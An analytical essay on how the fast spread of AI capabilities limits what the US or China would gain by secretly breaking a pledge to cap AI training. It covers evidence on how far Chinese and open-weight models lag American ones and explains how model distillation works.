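# How the spread of AI capabilities limits what a state gains by secretly breaking an AI pledge

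## What a secretly broken AI pledge could gain

Suppose the United States and China agree not to train artificial intelligence (AI) models above a set level of capability, and one of them secretly trains such a model. The state that broke the agreement (the cheater) now has a more capable model than the state that kept it (the complier). The value of this advantage depends partly on how soon the complier could have an equally capable model. AI capability has so far spread quickly between developers. Rivals imitate published methods, hire each other's staff, download models that others give away, train on the answers of better models, and sometimes steal. If capability also spreads this way from a secret programme, a process called diffusion, cheating gives only a short advantage, but if secrecy stops the spread, the advantage could last long enough to matter.

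An AI pledge can be a treaty, a joint statement by two presidents, or an oral understanding, though looser wording makes it harder to tell when a country has broken it. Either country could cheat, and either could be ahead in AI when the cheating starts.

"Diffusion" here means the spread of AI capabilities from one country or developer to another, which could undo a cheater's lead. Some authors use the word for the adoption of a technology across an economy. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, uses it this way and argues that wide adoption helps a great power more than inventing the technology first. The two kinds of diffusion can happen at different speeds in the same country.

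### Models, access and computing power

Developers train a modern AI model by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until the model gives good answers. Anyone who has the weights can alter the model and run it on suitable machines. Many companies keep the weights of their best models on their own servers and sell access. Customers send questions over the internet and get answers back, and the company can watch for abuse or close an account. Other developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Nobody can recall an open-weight release, because the copies are on other people's machines. A developer may also announce a model but let only a few partners use it. Rivals at least learn from such a withheld model that the capability is possible, whereas they learn nothing from a hidden programme unless something leaks.

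A model's weights are of little use without compute, the computing power that specialised chips supply for training and running models. Chips are physical goods that cannot be copied like weights, and a government can block their export. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the H200, a second-tier chip from the American company Nvidia, remained the most advanced one China could buy under licence. That same week the Commerce Department moved to restrict advanced chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese customers can rent them. A Chinese complier that stole an American cheater's weights might therefore be unable to run the model on the same scale.

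The frontier is the level of the most capable models that exist at a given time. Outsiders usually judge it by the models that companies announce. If there is a hidden programme, that judgement could be wrong, and a state that keeps the pledge might think it is at the frontier when it is well behind.

### Four parts of the gain

What a state gains by secretly breaking an AI pledge depends on how far ahead it gets, how long it stays ahead, what it can do in that time, and what it loses if the other side finds out.

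How far a cheater can get ahead depends on the hidden programme's resources and the age of the pledge. If both states stopped last month just short of what they could build, the first secret training run yields a small lead. If they stopped five years ago, and chips and methods have improved since, a cheater could advance a long way in one run, but so could the complier once it decided to.

How long the cheater's lead would last is hard to estimate, because a complier that believes the pledge is holding won't try to exceed the agreed level, however easy that would be. The complier's delay is the time it takes to discover the breach plus the time it takes to catch up, and the spread of AI capabilities mainly shortens the catching up. Leaked methods and hired engineers speed that up but do less to reveal the breach, although a defecting engineer could do both. The cheater may also keep training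 in the meantime, in which case the complier would only reach a level the cheater has already passed.

In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, the American law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue that military AI is a continuing accumulation of capabilities, not a race with a finish line. They think a lead brings only small and temporary rewards because knowledge leaks. Their best example is o1, the first "reasoning" model from the American company OpenAI, released in September 2024. OpenAI said little about its methods, but the release showed competitors that the approach worked, and four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek had a model of the same kind. Arbel and Tokson argue that a state could win such a contest for good only by using its temporary lead to disable its rival permanently, whether by conquering it, destroying its ability to do AI research, or credibly threatening to annihilate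 it.

They concede that some leads have lasted for decades, such as those in stealth aircraft and extreme ultraviolet lithography (the technique used to make the most advanced chips). They attribute these leads to industrial capacity, capital and unwritten manufacturing know-how. They doubt that the owner of an AI system good enough to improve itself would pull ahead faster and faster, because returns to research usually diminish and hardware and electricity would become bottlenecks. That expectation is reasonable, but the process is untested, and a government tempted to cheat might well bet that its lead would accelerate.

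The larger difficulty in applying their argument to a broken pledge is that o1 was on sale. Most of their cases involve work that somebody published, released or sold, and a state cheating in secret would do none of these things. Theft is the exception, and they note that AI companies' networked data centres are easier targets than classified government facilities. But a state hiding a forbidden programme would have good reason to move it into a classified facility.

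The point about permanent advantage still holds despite the objection. A six-month lead is worth little if it only gives the cheater better software for that time, but it is worth a great deal if the cheater can use it to gain something that lasts, such as continuing access to the other side's military networks.

A state caught cheating might face sanctions, sabotage, or the loss of other agreements, but the most predictable penalty is that the other state stops complying too. This is a real loss for a state that valued the other's restraint, but not much of one for a state that signed only to cheat.

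A rough inequality ties the parts together. Cheating pays if

B(d, T) > p × C

where d is the size of the lead, T its duration, B the value of what the cheater can do with a lead of that size for that long (less the expense of the programme), p the chance of discovery and C the cost that follows. Diffusion lowers T. How much this takes off the gain depends on the shape of B. Suppose that a cheater needs eight months with its hidden model to find and exploit the weak points in a rival's networks. Cutting its lead from twelve months to six then wipes out nearly all of the gain, while cutting it from thirty months to fifteen takes away nothing. A benefit that builds up evenly, such as somewhat faster research each month, would halve in both cases.

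Using a secret lead can also shorten it. A cheater that uses its model for a conspicuous cyberattack or a visibly new weapon is more likely to be discovered, and it gives the state that kept the pledge a reason to start advancing its own AI. Wide commercial use would reveal the most. A secret lead therefore offers little of the economy-wide adoption that Ding thinks decisive. It is mostly useful for intelligence, military planning, weapons research, and developing the next model, which a state can do quietly.

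### What the pledge covers

Diffusion most directly affects the gain from secretly breaking a limit on training, as in the opening example. The cheater's advantage is a capability that the complier lacks, so the advantage shrinks if the complier can copy it.

A pledge on release would let each state build what it likes but restrict what its developers publish or sell, for instance by forbidding open-weight releases above some level. A state could hardly break this pledge in secret by releasing a model openly, because the release would be public and the state that kept the pledge could download the model too. The remaining way to cheat is to quietly transfer weights to an ally, a state company or a proxy group. This gives the cheater influence or deniability, but little or no technical lead, and it creates more places from which the weights can leak.

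Promises about safety practice might require developers to test models before release or to guard their weights against theft. A cheater that skips this work saves time and money. If the agreed tests take three months, skipping them brings each model out up to three months earlier. The complier cannot get the same saving without skipping the tests too. But once the cheater sells access to the untested model, the complier can study and imitate it like any tested one. A cheater that breaks a promise to guard its weights also makes its own lead easier to steal.

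Some pledges restrict how states use AI. Two states might agree that a human must take every decision to launch nuclear weapons, or must approve any major military operation that AI recommends. Breaking such a promise may require no capability that the other side lacks. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, said in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that China's army has sought to use AI to speed up its decisions and so act faster than its adversaries. A cheater would gain speed by removing the human. A complying state with comparable systems could do the same without learning anything from the cheater, but its promise and the fear of a catastrophic error hold it back. The spread of AI capabilities therefore does little to reduce the cheater's gain, which depends mostly on whether the complying state can tell, before a crisis, that the cheater's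 human approval has become a formality.

### Pulling away and catching up

If the leading state secretly breaks the pledge, it widens its lead over its rival. Its hidden model is more advanced than anything the rival has seen, so the rival must rediscover or steal the methods used to build it.

For a follower, the gain from cheating depends largely on how the two sides drew the limit. If the pledge sets a common ceiling at the leader's present level, the follower cheats only if it goes above that level, and it can use whatever the leader has published or put on sale to reach it. If the pledge freezes each state at its own present level, any catching up is a breach, and the spread of capabilities makes that breach easier. In both cases the follower first gains by closing the gap, which the leader may feel as a serious loss. To gain a lead of its own, the follower must pass the leader's level,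 where it no longer has anyone to copy.

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* that China favours international limits on AI because it "intends to cheat." They expect that American courts would hold American companies to an agreement, while the Communist Party would make sure that nobody in China obeyed it. They compare this with Germany's conduct under the Versailles Treaty and the Soviet Union's under nuclear arms control. They add that China is behind in large general-purpose models and the hardware to run them, so it gains whenever everyone else slows down while it speeds up.

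The claim about China's intent rests on analogy and on its record in trade agreements, which justify suspicion but fall short of evidence of a plan. The contrast between legal systems also doesn't rule out American cheating, since courts can restrain a company more easily than a classified government project they never hear about. The argument from China's position as a follower is stronger, because it would apply to any state in that position, whatever its character.

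Dodge and Hochberg could be right about Beijing's willingness to cheat even if Arbel and Tokson are right that leads are brief. A government decides whether to cheat based on how long it expects its lead to last. If it expects a two-year lead but gets five months, diffusion will have limited its gain without deterring it.

### What Washington and Beijing have promised so far

As of December 2026, the two governments have not announced any limit on training. Their public commitments concern the military use of AI and talks with each other about its dangers.

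The oldest of these pledges dates from November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement included no way to check compliance.

Donald Trump's September 2026 summit with Xi in Washington ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*), but it produced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House fact sheet on both, and *Urgent* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, confirms them. Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng lead the dialogue and have held a first session, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, and the two sides set the next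 round for November. Trump ruled out anything more restrictive. He said in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" because it led by "at least a year, maybe a year and a half". This is a politician's estimate, but it shows that the leading state may see a mutual limit as a rival's attempt to stop it.

According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said before the next meeting that he expected the dialogue to cover good practice in testing advanced models before release. Exchanging good practice would fall short of a promise to follow it.

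Trump and Xi met again on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen, and accounts of what they agreed differ. Bessent told CNBC the next day that both presidents wanted humans involved in any military decision that AI makes, and no autonomy for AI in major military actions. According to VOA, no written statement from the talks contains this. Trump announced "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no detail on their content, their timing or how they would apply. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for coordination against AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control. Xinhua's fuller Chinese report, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* ("Xi Jinping meets US President Trump") by 杨 and 王 (2026), adds that Trump proposed closer cooperation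 on super intelligence, farm products and energy. Neither Xinhua account mentions military decisions, guardrails or a new session of the dialogue.

Either state could thus secretly train a more capable model today without breaking any publicly known promise to the other. A state could break the Shenzhen understanding, but TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, and that the two have not yet settled which operations count as major. Nor have they announced a penalty. The closest thing to one is that a government that felt cheated could withdraw the lower tariffs the two countries have agreed on for $30 billion of goods in each direction, in economic talks that Bessent and He also lead.

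## How far followers trail the leaders, from DeepSeek to 2026

People usually cite DeepSeek's response to o1, which took four months, as proof that AI leads are short. Newer estimates for the models of 2026 range from about two to eight months. All these figures come from released or announced models, so they measure how fast followers catch up when they can see what they are chasing. A government that used them to predict how long a secret lead would last would be assuming that followers move just as fast without that information.

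### DeepSeek's reply to o1

OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of o1, on 12 September 2024. Unlike most earlier chatbots, which began answering at once, it first wrote out a long series of intermediate steps in which it checked and corrected its work. As a result, it solved far more problems in mathematics and programming. OpenAI showed customers only a summary of these steps. It cited competitive advantage as one reason for hiding the full text, which rivals could have used to train their own models. The finished o1 went on sale in December.

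DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. It gave away the weights and explained the training in a paper, *DeepSeek-R1* by Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025). The method needed none of OpenAI's hidden text. DeepSeek started from V3-Base, a general model it had released a month earlier, and set it problems in mathematics, programming and logic whose answers a computer could check. The model wrote 16 attempts at each problem. A program gave each attempt a score r, for a correct answer and for the right layout, and the training then compared the attempts with one another:

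A = (r − average of the 16 scores) / (standard deviation of the 16 scores)

An attempt with a positive A became more likely in future, and one with a negative A less likely.

DeepSeek gave this first version, R1-Zero, no worked examples of good reasoning. Over 10,400 training steps, its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school pupils, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its answers grew longer as it rechecked its steps more often. Those answers were hard to read and mixed Chinese with English, so DeepSeek built R1 in several further stages, using a few thousand readable examples and later about 800,000 more. Three-quarters of the larger set were reasoning problems with solutions from an earlier version of the model.

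By DeepSeek's own figures, R1 matched o1 in mathematics and on some programming tests. It scored 79.8% on the AIME mathematics exam to o1's 79.2%, and 49.2% to o1's 48.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software. o1 did better on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions (75.7% to 71.5%), and on SimpleQA, a test of factual recall (47.0% to 30.1%). R1's AIME score was far above o1-preview's 44.6%.

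Outside tests gave less favorable results. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an analysis based on unusual machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, credits R1 as the first really capable open reasoning model but finds that it did not fully catch up. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US Commerce Department, compared R1 and two later DeepSeek models with American ones. In software engineering and cybersecurity, the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model. Guo and colleagues had already explained part of this weakness, saying they had applied little of the new training to software work because checking each job takes so long.

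Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) go further in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, claiming that nobody did any economically valuable work with R1. That is surely too strong. CAISI found that downloads of DeepSeek's models had grown by nearly 1,000% since January 2025, though a download is not itself paid work. More usefully, Cloutier and colleagues contrast R1 with two recent Chinese models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, which they consider capable of many of the coding tasks that earn the American company Anthropic its money. A follower can evidently match a leader's test scores well before it matches the usefulness that a state breaking a pledge wants.

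### What the six million dollars covered

Newspapers reported that DeepSeek had built its model for less than $6 million. The figure comes from DeepSeek's report on V3, the general model from which it built R1. Training V3 took 2.788 million hours of chip time, which DeepSeek priced at an assumed rent of $2 an hour, for a total of $5.576 million. This covers one successful training run. DeepSeek stated that it excludes earlier research and trial experiments. It also excludes salaries, the price of buying the chips, and the extra training that turned V3 into R1. DeepSeek later put the cost of that extra training at about $294,000.

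DeepSeek's successful run used 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. Nvidia made the H800 for China as a version of its H100 with slower connections between chips, to comply with the 2022 American export rules. The United States banned H800 sales to China in October 2023, so although Nvidia had sold the chips legally, a Chinese company could no longer buy them openly by the time R1 came out.

On 27 January 2025 Nvidia's shares fell by 17%. The company lost about $590 billion in value, then the largest one-day loss for any company on the American stock market. Investors feared that good models would need far fewer chips than expected.

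Many commentators concluded that American leads were short and that export controls had failed. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, disagreed in an essay that same week. He argued that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls by a factor of about four each year, and that V3 was an expected point on this curve. Anthropic had trained a somewhat better model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, nine to twelve months earlier for a few tens of millions of dollars. If that cost was $30 million, a fourfold drop would bring it to $7.5 million a year later, not far from DeepSeek's figure. He estimated that V3 came close to American models seven to ten months older.

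Amodei thought R1 itself was easy to explain. Training models to reason was new, everyone was spending little on it, and small sums still brought large gains, so several companies could reach the same level at once. He expected this to end as the leaders spent more. He had an interest in this conclusion, because his company competes with DeepSeek and he was arguing for tighter chip controls. But his cost arithmetic holds up whatever his motives, and it doesn't really contradict the view that leads are short, because a rival seven to ten months behind at a fraction of the price is still close.

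The disagreement matters more for explaining why a follower catches up. If costs fall because the whole field keeps finding better methods, a follower can reach last year's frontier without copying the leader. A pledge might slow this down, since companies would have less reason to do research aimed at building better models.

### Two ways to measure a lag

Analysts can measure a follower's lag in two ways. They can count the months since the leader first reached the follower's current score, or divide the current gap in points by the number of points the leader gains in a year. Both methods need a scale that covers many models. The most widely used is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI development, calculates it by combining results from many benchmarks (standard tests) into one number.

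Date matching is inexact because leaders advance in jumps, whenever they release a model. scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, points out that a follower's score usually falls between those of two of the leader's models, so the analyst must choose the one above, the one below, or a smooth line through them all. For example, Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, scores 151.6 in Epoch's table, between OpenAI's GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025). Moonshot is five months behind if we count from Gemini 3 Pro and eight and a half months behind if we count from GPT-5.

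The points method avoids that choice. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank concerned with technological rivalry, gives suitable figures in SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026). It puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models at about 3 points in January 2025, when R1 came out, and about 9 points in November 2025. It also gives scores for two models of 2026, 163 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 158 for Moonshot's Kimi K3, which are 5 points apart. Epoch has estimated the frontier's recent rise at about 15 points a year, so:

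- January 2025: 3 ÷ 15 × 12 ≈ 2 months
- November 2025: 9 ÷ 15 × 12 ≈ 7 months
- Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3: 5 ÷ 15 × 12 = 4 months

These results are rough. SCSP read the first two gaps off a chart, and an error of one point changes the result by almost a month. The third compares two chosen models, which may not have been the best on each side on the same day. A single release can also change the result immediately. Gemini 3 Pro scored about 3.5 points more than GPT-5, which the formula converts to nearly three months.

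The assumption of steady progress fails altogether for earlier years. In September 2023 the gap on SCSP's chart was about 26 points, which would be 21 months at 15 points a year. Epoch, which compares the dates when each country reached the same capability level, has never found a gap between the two countries longer than 14 months. GPT-4 had raised the frontier sharply that March, so the gap in points was large even though it had opened recently.

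The scores are also too uncertain for a policy to depend on the difference between a four-month lag and a five-month one. Epoch's margin of error for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3, and the top of that range is above 157.7, the score of the best American model in its table at the time.

Across the three results, the gap widened during 2025, as Amodei had expected it would once the leaders spent more on reasoning. It then seems to have narrowed again in 2026, which he had not predicted. R1's two-month lag looks unusually short, and the seven-month lag looks longer than usual.

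### Estimates for 2025 and 2026

Several organisations have published their own estimates of the lag. Epoch AI has compared Chinese models with American ones, and open-weight models with closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private. Its *Open-weight models* (2026) introduces a separate index for cyber capabilities. Artificial Analysis, which tests models for business customers, used its own index in *State of AI China Q2 2025 Highlights* (2025). CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated by then. The UK government's AI Security Institute studied cyber tasks.

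| Source | Comparison | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | American and Chinese models, ECI | 2023 to late 2025 | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | Closed and open-weight models, ECI | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months on average |
| Artificial Analysis | American and Chinese models, its own index | Mid-2025 | Under 3 months |
| Epoch AI | Closed and open-weight models, ECI | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
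| CAISI | American models and DeepSeek V4 Pro, five fields | April 2026 | About 8 months |
| UK AI Security Institute | Cyber tasks | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Closed and open-weight models, cyber tests | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

Open-weight models and Chinese models are now nearly the same group, because almost all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed. Yet Epoch finds a lag of seven months for Chinese models and only three or four for open-weight models. This is partly because Meta, an American company, made some of the best open-weight models in 2023 and 2024, which shortened the open-weight lag but not the Chinese one. The Chinese figure also includes the 14 months it took for a Chinese model to pass GPT-4, in May 2024.

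The rest comes from how near misses are treated. For its 2026 estimate, Epoch took the best open-weight model available on each day from 1 January to 28 May and found the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better. It tested significance by repeatedly resampling its benchmark results and recalculating the scores, and counted an open-weight model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5% of these recalculations. This rule favors the follower. When Epoch required the open-weight model to have the higher score outright, the lag grew from four months to six. The points method gives a result close to the stricter rule's, since Epoch's average gap of 8 points in those months, at 15 points a year, is a little over six months.

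Counting every day also includes the time between a follower's releases. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) counts only on release days and gets shorter lags. By that method, the Chinese model GLM-5.2, which scored 51 on Artificial Analysis's index in June 2026, was 3.4 months behind, the time since GPT-5.4 had reached that level. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5, had already scored 60. A complier would care about its position every day, including between releases, so the daily average is the better guide for estimating a cheater's advantage.

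### Why one model can be two months behind or eight

DeepSeek's V4 Pro came out in April 2026. According to DeepSeek's own results, it was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, both roughly two months old. CAISI found it closest to GPT-5, which was eight months old. Both tested the same model, so their results differ because they used different tests.

CAISI treats models like pupils and test questions like exam questions. Each model i gets an ability θ and each question j a difficulty δ, and the chance of a correct answer depends only on the difference between them:

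chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI then estimates the model abilities and task difficulties that best explain all the results, giving equal weight to cyber tasks, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Each additional 200 points on its scale triples a model's odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5, released within a day of V4 Pro, scored 1,260 to V4 Pro's 800, which gives it about twelve times the odds. On a task that V4 Pro would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

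The two models are close on well-known public tests. V4 Pro scored 97% on a set of AIME-style problems against GPT-5.5's 100%, and both scored 96% on a university mathematics contest. The gap was wider on PortBench, a test CAISI built and keeps secret, in which models must rewrite software tools in a different programming language. V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by 46% to 79% on ARC-AGI-2, an abstract reasoning test whose questions are also private, and by 32% to 71% on a set of hard hacking exercises.

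A developer can more easily tune its model to a test when the questions are public, whether on purpose or because the answers end up in the training data. Epoch suspects that open-weight developers pursue public benchmarks more aggressively, which is partly why it expects its own estimate of the lag to be too low. *How far behind are open models*, a comparison on the forum LessWrong, found that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two, though it acknowledges that its evidence is thin. It also notes that tests with secret questions may overstate the gap, because testers often rent open-weight models from outside companies, which sometimes run them badly.

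That last problem is unlikely to explain CAISI's result. CAISI ran V4 Pro on its own rented chips with the settings DeepSeek recommends, after checking that it could reproduce one of DeepSeek's published scores. It also chose its tests before seeing the results. Some caution is still warranted because CAISI is a government agency comparing its own country's products with a rival's. When it published its 2025 evaluation, the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, said it showed "DeepSeek trailing far behind". But CAISI's tone changes with the evidence. Two months later, CAISI (2025) described Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking as a sign of growing depth in China's AI industry, while still placing it behind the American leaders.

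The longer estimates are more relevant to a secret breach, because hacking and weapons research involve new questions whose answers nobody has published. Epoch's estimate of six to seven months on cyber tests and CAISI's estimate of eight months across five fields are probably closer to the advantage a cheater would notice than the three or four months estimated from general indices.

### Finished models and released models

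All these lags are measured between release dates, but a cheater's gain depends on when models are finished, which can be months earlier. OpenAI announced o3, the successor to o1, in December 2024 and released it in April 2025. No Chinese model had yet passed o3 in Epoch's comparison, which covers models up to about the end of 2025. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 passed it in January 2026, scoring 148.2 to o3's 147.3 in Epoch's later table. That was nine months after o3's release and thirteen months after its announcement.

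Release dates also understate R1's lag. The finished o1 went on sale about six weeks before R1, but OpenAI had published test results for it in September, alongside o1-preview. DeepSeek was therefore at least four months behind, even on the tests where R1 matched o1.

The correction is simple to write down:

real lag = lag between releases + leader's delay before release − follower's delay before release

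If an American developer waits four months to release a finished model and a Chinese developer waits one, a seven-month gap between their releases means a ten-month gap between the dates they finished the models. Outsiders usually don't know either delay. Epoch adds that leading closed developers don't always release their best models, for safety, business or competitive reasons, and comparisons of public models leave out the unreleased ones.

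The real lag could also be shorter than the public one if a Chinese state laboratory has a better model than anything DeepSeek or Moonshot has released. This seems less likely while Chinese companies compete by giving their best models away, but the release record can't rule it out.

### Following without a leader

Followers have stayed within months of the frontier at a time when leaders announced their results, sold access to their models and let outsiders test them. It is hard to say how much slower followers would have been if leaders had done none of this.

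DeepSeek did some of the work itself. Its researchers had published the training method that compares a model's attempts with one another in early 2024, months before o1-preview appeared, and they also had a strong general model. Guo and colleagues think the essential ingredients were hard questions, a reliable way to check answers, and enough compute. A capable laboratory can put these together by itself once it has reason to believe they will work, and o1 had provided that reason.

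DeepSeek also had help that a hidden programme would not give its followers. Some of the web pages in V3-Base's training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. Guo and colleagues deny deliberately adding such text in the final part of training, but they accept that V3-Base may have learned from those models indirectly. American companies also accuse DeepSeek of deliberately copying from them.

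Chinese companies took 14 months to pass GPT-4 but followed o1 quickly, which suggests that the type of advance matters. GPT-4 came from a very large training run, and passing it took that long even though the companies could see that it worked. The reasoning method behind o1 was a comparatively cheap addition to a general model that DeepSeek already had. If a cheater's advantage came mostly from scale, the complier would need time to assemble chips and data even if it learned of the breach at once. If the advantage came from a new method, the complier could catch up cheaply, but only after finding out what the method was or inventing it independently. Secrecy would therefore slow followers most on new methods, where they have so far caught up fastest.

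Some work on AI agreements already treats the public lag as fixed. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) considers how a limit on training compute might end, and assumes that the United States stays about seven months ahead of China. He notes that what the signatories want may depend sensitively on this gap. Seven months fairly describes the gap on the day the two countries sign, but it is a much weaker guide to the gap two years later if neither has released a model above the limit and one has secretly built one.

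## Distillation: training one model on another's answers

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the "student", on the answers of another, usually stronger model, the "teacher". The student gains some of the teacher's abilities even if its developer does not know how the teacher was built. American AI companies accuse their Chinese rivals of doing this to American models on an enormous scale. If they are right, Chinese models have stayed within months of American ones partly because Chinese developers could query the American models. Outsiders could not do the same with a model that a cheating state kept hidden.

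### Matching the teacher's probabilities

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) named the method in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. A large network is more accurate than a small one but costs too much to run for millions of users, so the three researchers, who worked at Google, trained a small network to imitate the large one.

A network that recognises pictures gives every possible label a score, z, and turns the scores into probabilities. An ordinary training example tells it only that a picture shows a BMW. The large network's probabilities contain more than that, because they also show that the picture looks more like a garbage truck than a carrot. Such resemblances are much of what the network has learned, but the probabilities of the wrong labels are so tiny that they barely affect the student's training. Hinton and his co-authors enlarged them by dividing each score by a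 "temperature" T:

q_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Suppose the scores for BMW, garbage truck and carrot are 6, 2 and 0. At T = 1 the probabilities are 98%, 1.8% and 0.2%. At T = 4 they are 63%, 23% and 14%, and the student can learn from all three.

Training then adjusts the student to make this quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

L = λ × T² × (−Σ_i p_i log q_i) + (1 − λ) × (−log q_correct)

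The first part measures how far the student's probabilities q are from the teacher's probabilities p, both at temperature T. The second measures the student's error on the correct label, at temperature 1. The weight λ sets the balance between them, and the best results came from putting most of the weight on the first part. A higher temperature weakens the first part's effect on training by a factor of T², so the formula multiplies that part by T² to compensate.

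Hinton and colleagues tried this on handwritten digits. The large network made 67 errors on the test set, and a smaller one with ordinary training made 146. The smaller network made only 74 when it was trained to match the large one's outputs at a temperature of 20. In another trial, they removed every 3 from the student's training examples. After they corrected the student's tendency to choose the unseen label "3" too rarely, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities that the teacher gave to "3" for images of other digits.

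### Learning from text alone

A language model also works with probabilities. At each point in its answer it gives one to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). A developer that owns the teacher, or holds its weights, can train a student on all of these. A paying customer normally gets only the text, so the student can learn only which tokens the teacher chose:

L = −Σ_t log q(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_(t−1))

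Here x is the prompt and y_t is the t-th token of the teacher's answer. Developers use the same loss to train a model on web pages, but in distillation another model wrote the text. A single chosen token gives the student less information than the teacher's full set of probabilities would. An answer that includes its working makes up for some of this, because the student trains on every step and not just the result.

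To distill a model, a developer chooses prompts, collects the teacher's answers, discards the bad ones and trains the student on the rest. DeepSeek described each of these steps in *DeepSeek-R1*, where it distilled its own reasoning model into smaller ones. It reused the roughly 800,000 examples from R1's own training, most of them mathematics and programming problems. An early version of R1 had written several answers to each problem, and DeepSeek had kept only the correct ones. It had also discarded reasoning that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs. The examples averaged about 5,400 tokens. DeepSeek then trained six open-weight models from Alibaba and Meta on the whole set two or three times.

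The set comes to about 4.3 billion tokens, or 0.03% of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek trained V3, the general model it used to build R1. Distillation can use this little data because the student is already a capable general model. A developer without such a model would have to build or download one first.

Discarding the wrong answers is sometimes unnecessary. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) trained a student on R1's answers to 920 old problems from the AIME mathematics competition, including the wrong answers, which were about 15% of the total. The student still did better than models that had learned to reason by trial and error.

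A teacher can also grade the student's own answers. In "on-policy" distillation, the student writes an answer and the teacher's probabilities show where it went wrong. This takes a lot of compute, because the student must keep producing new text during training. *Fast and Effective On-Policy Distillation from Reasoning Prefixes* (2026) matched the full method's results using only the beginnings of the student's answers, which cut training compute by a factor of 2 to 40. A customer who can't see the teacher's probabilities can still ask it to grade answers against a list of criteria.

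### Why copying costs less than discovery

Leading developers' models now gain much of their ability through reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method that produced R1. If a model solves a hard problem once in a hundred tries, its developer pays for about a hundred answers to get a good one. A distiller may need to pay for only one answer if the teacher model has already learned to solve that problem.

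DeepSeek reports that reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, its first reasoning model, took 101,000 hours of chip time, while producing the training examples took 5,000. At the rent DeepSeek assumed, those hours cost $202,000 and $10,000. An outsider would instead pay the teacher model's owner for the answers, at a price that includes a profit, but would still avoid the cost of the reinforcement learning.

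DeepSeek also trained two copies of the same 32-billion-weight Alibaba model, one with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning and the other on the 800,000 examples.

| Model | Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | Graduate science (GPQA Diamond) | Programming (LiveCodeBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without long reasoning | 9.3% | 49.9% | 32.9% |
| Student, 1.5 billion weights | 28.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |
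| Student, 7 billion weights | 55.5% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| Student, 32 billion weights | 72.6% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| Same 32-billion model, reinforcement learning only | 47.0% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
| R1, the teacher, 671 billion weights | 79.8% | 71.5% | 65.9% |

The student beat its twin on every test. The conditions favoured distillation, since R1 was about twenty times larger than the student and had abilities that a small model would struggle to develop on its own. But a follower that can query a stronger rival's model has the same advantage.

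*Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) tests distillation between models of the same size. Reinforcement learning raised a small mathematics model's score from 62.6% to 74.8%. A copy of the original model, trained on the improved model's answers, reached 74.2%. When the original trained on its own answers, it reached only 63.4%, so the gain came from what the improved model had learned through reinforcement learning, not from the extra training.

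According to an Economist article that Hindustan Times republished in October 2026, more than half of American companies' compute goes to reinforcement learning and related methods, up from a twentieth in early 2024. A distiller saves more compute as the leaders devote more to this search.

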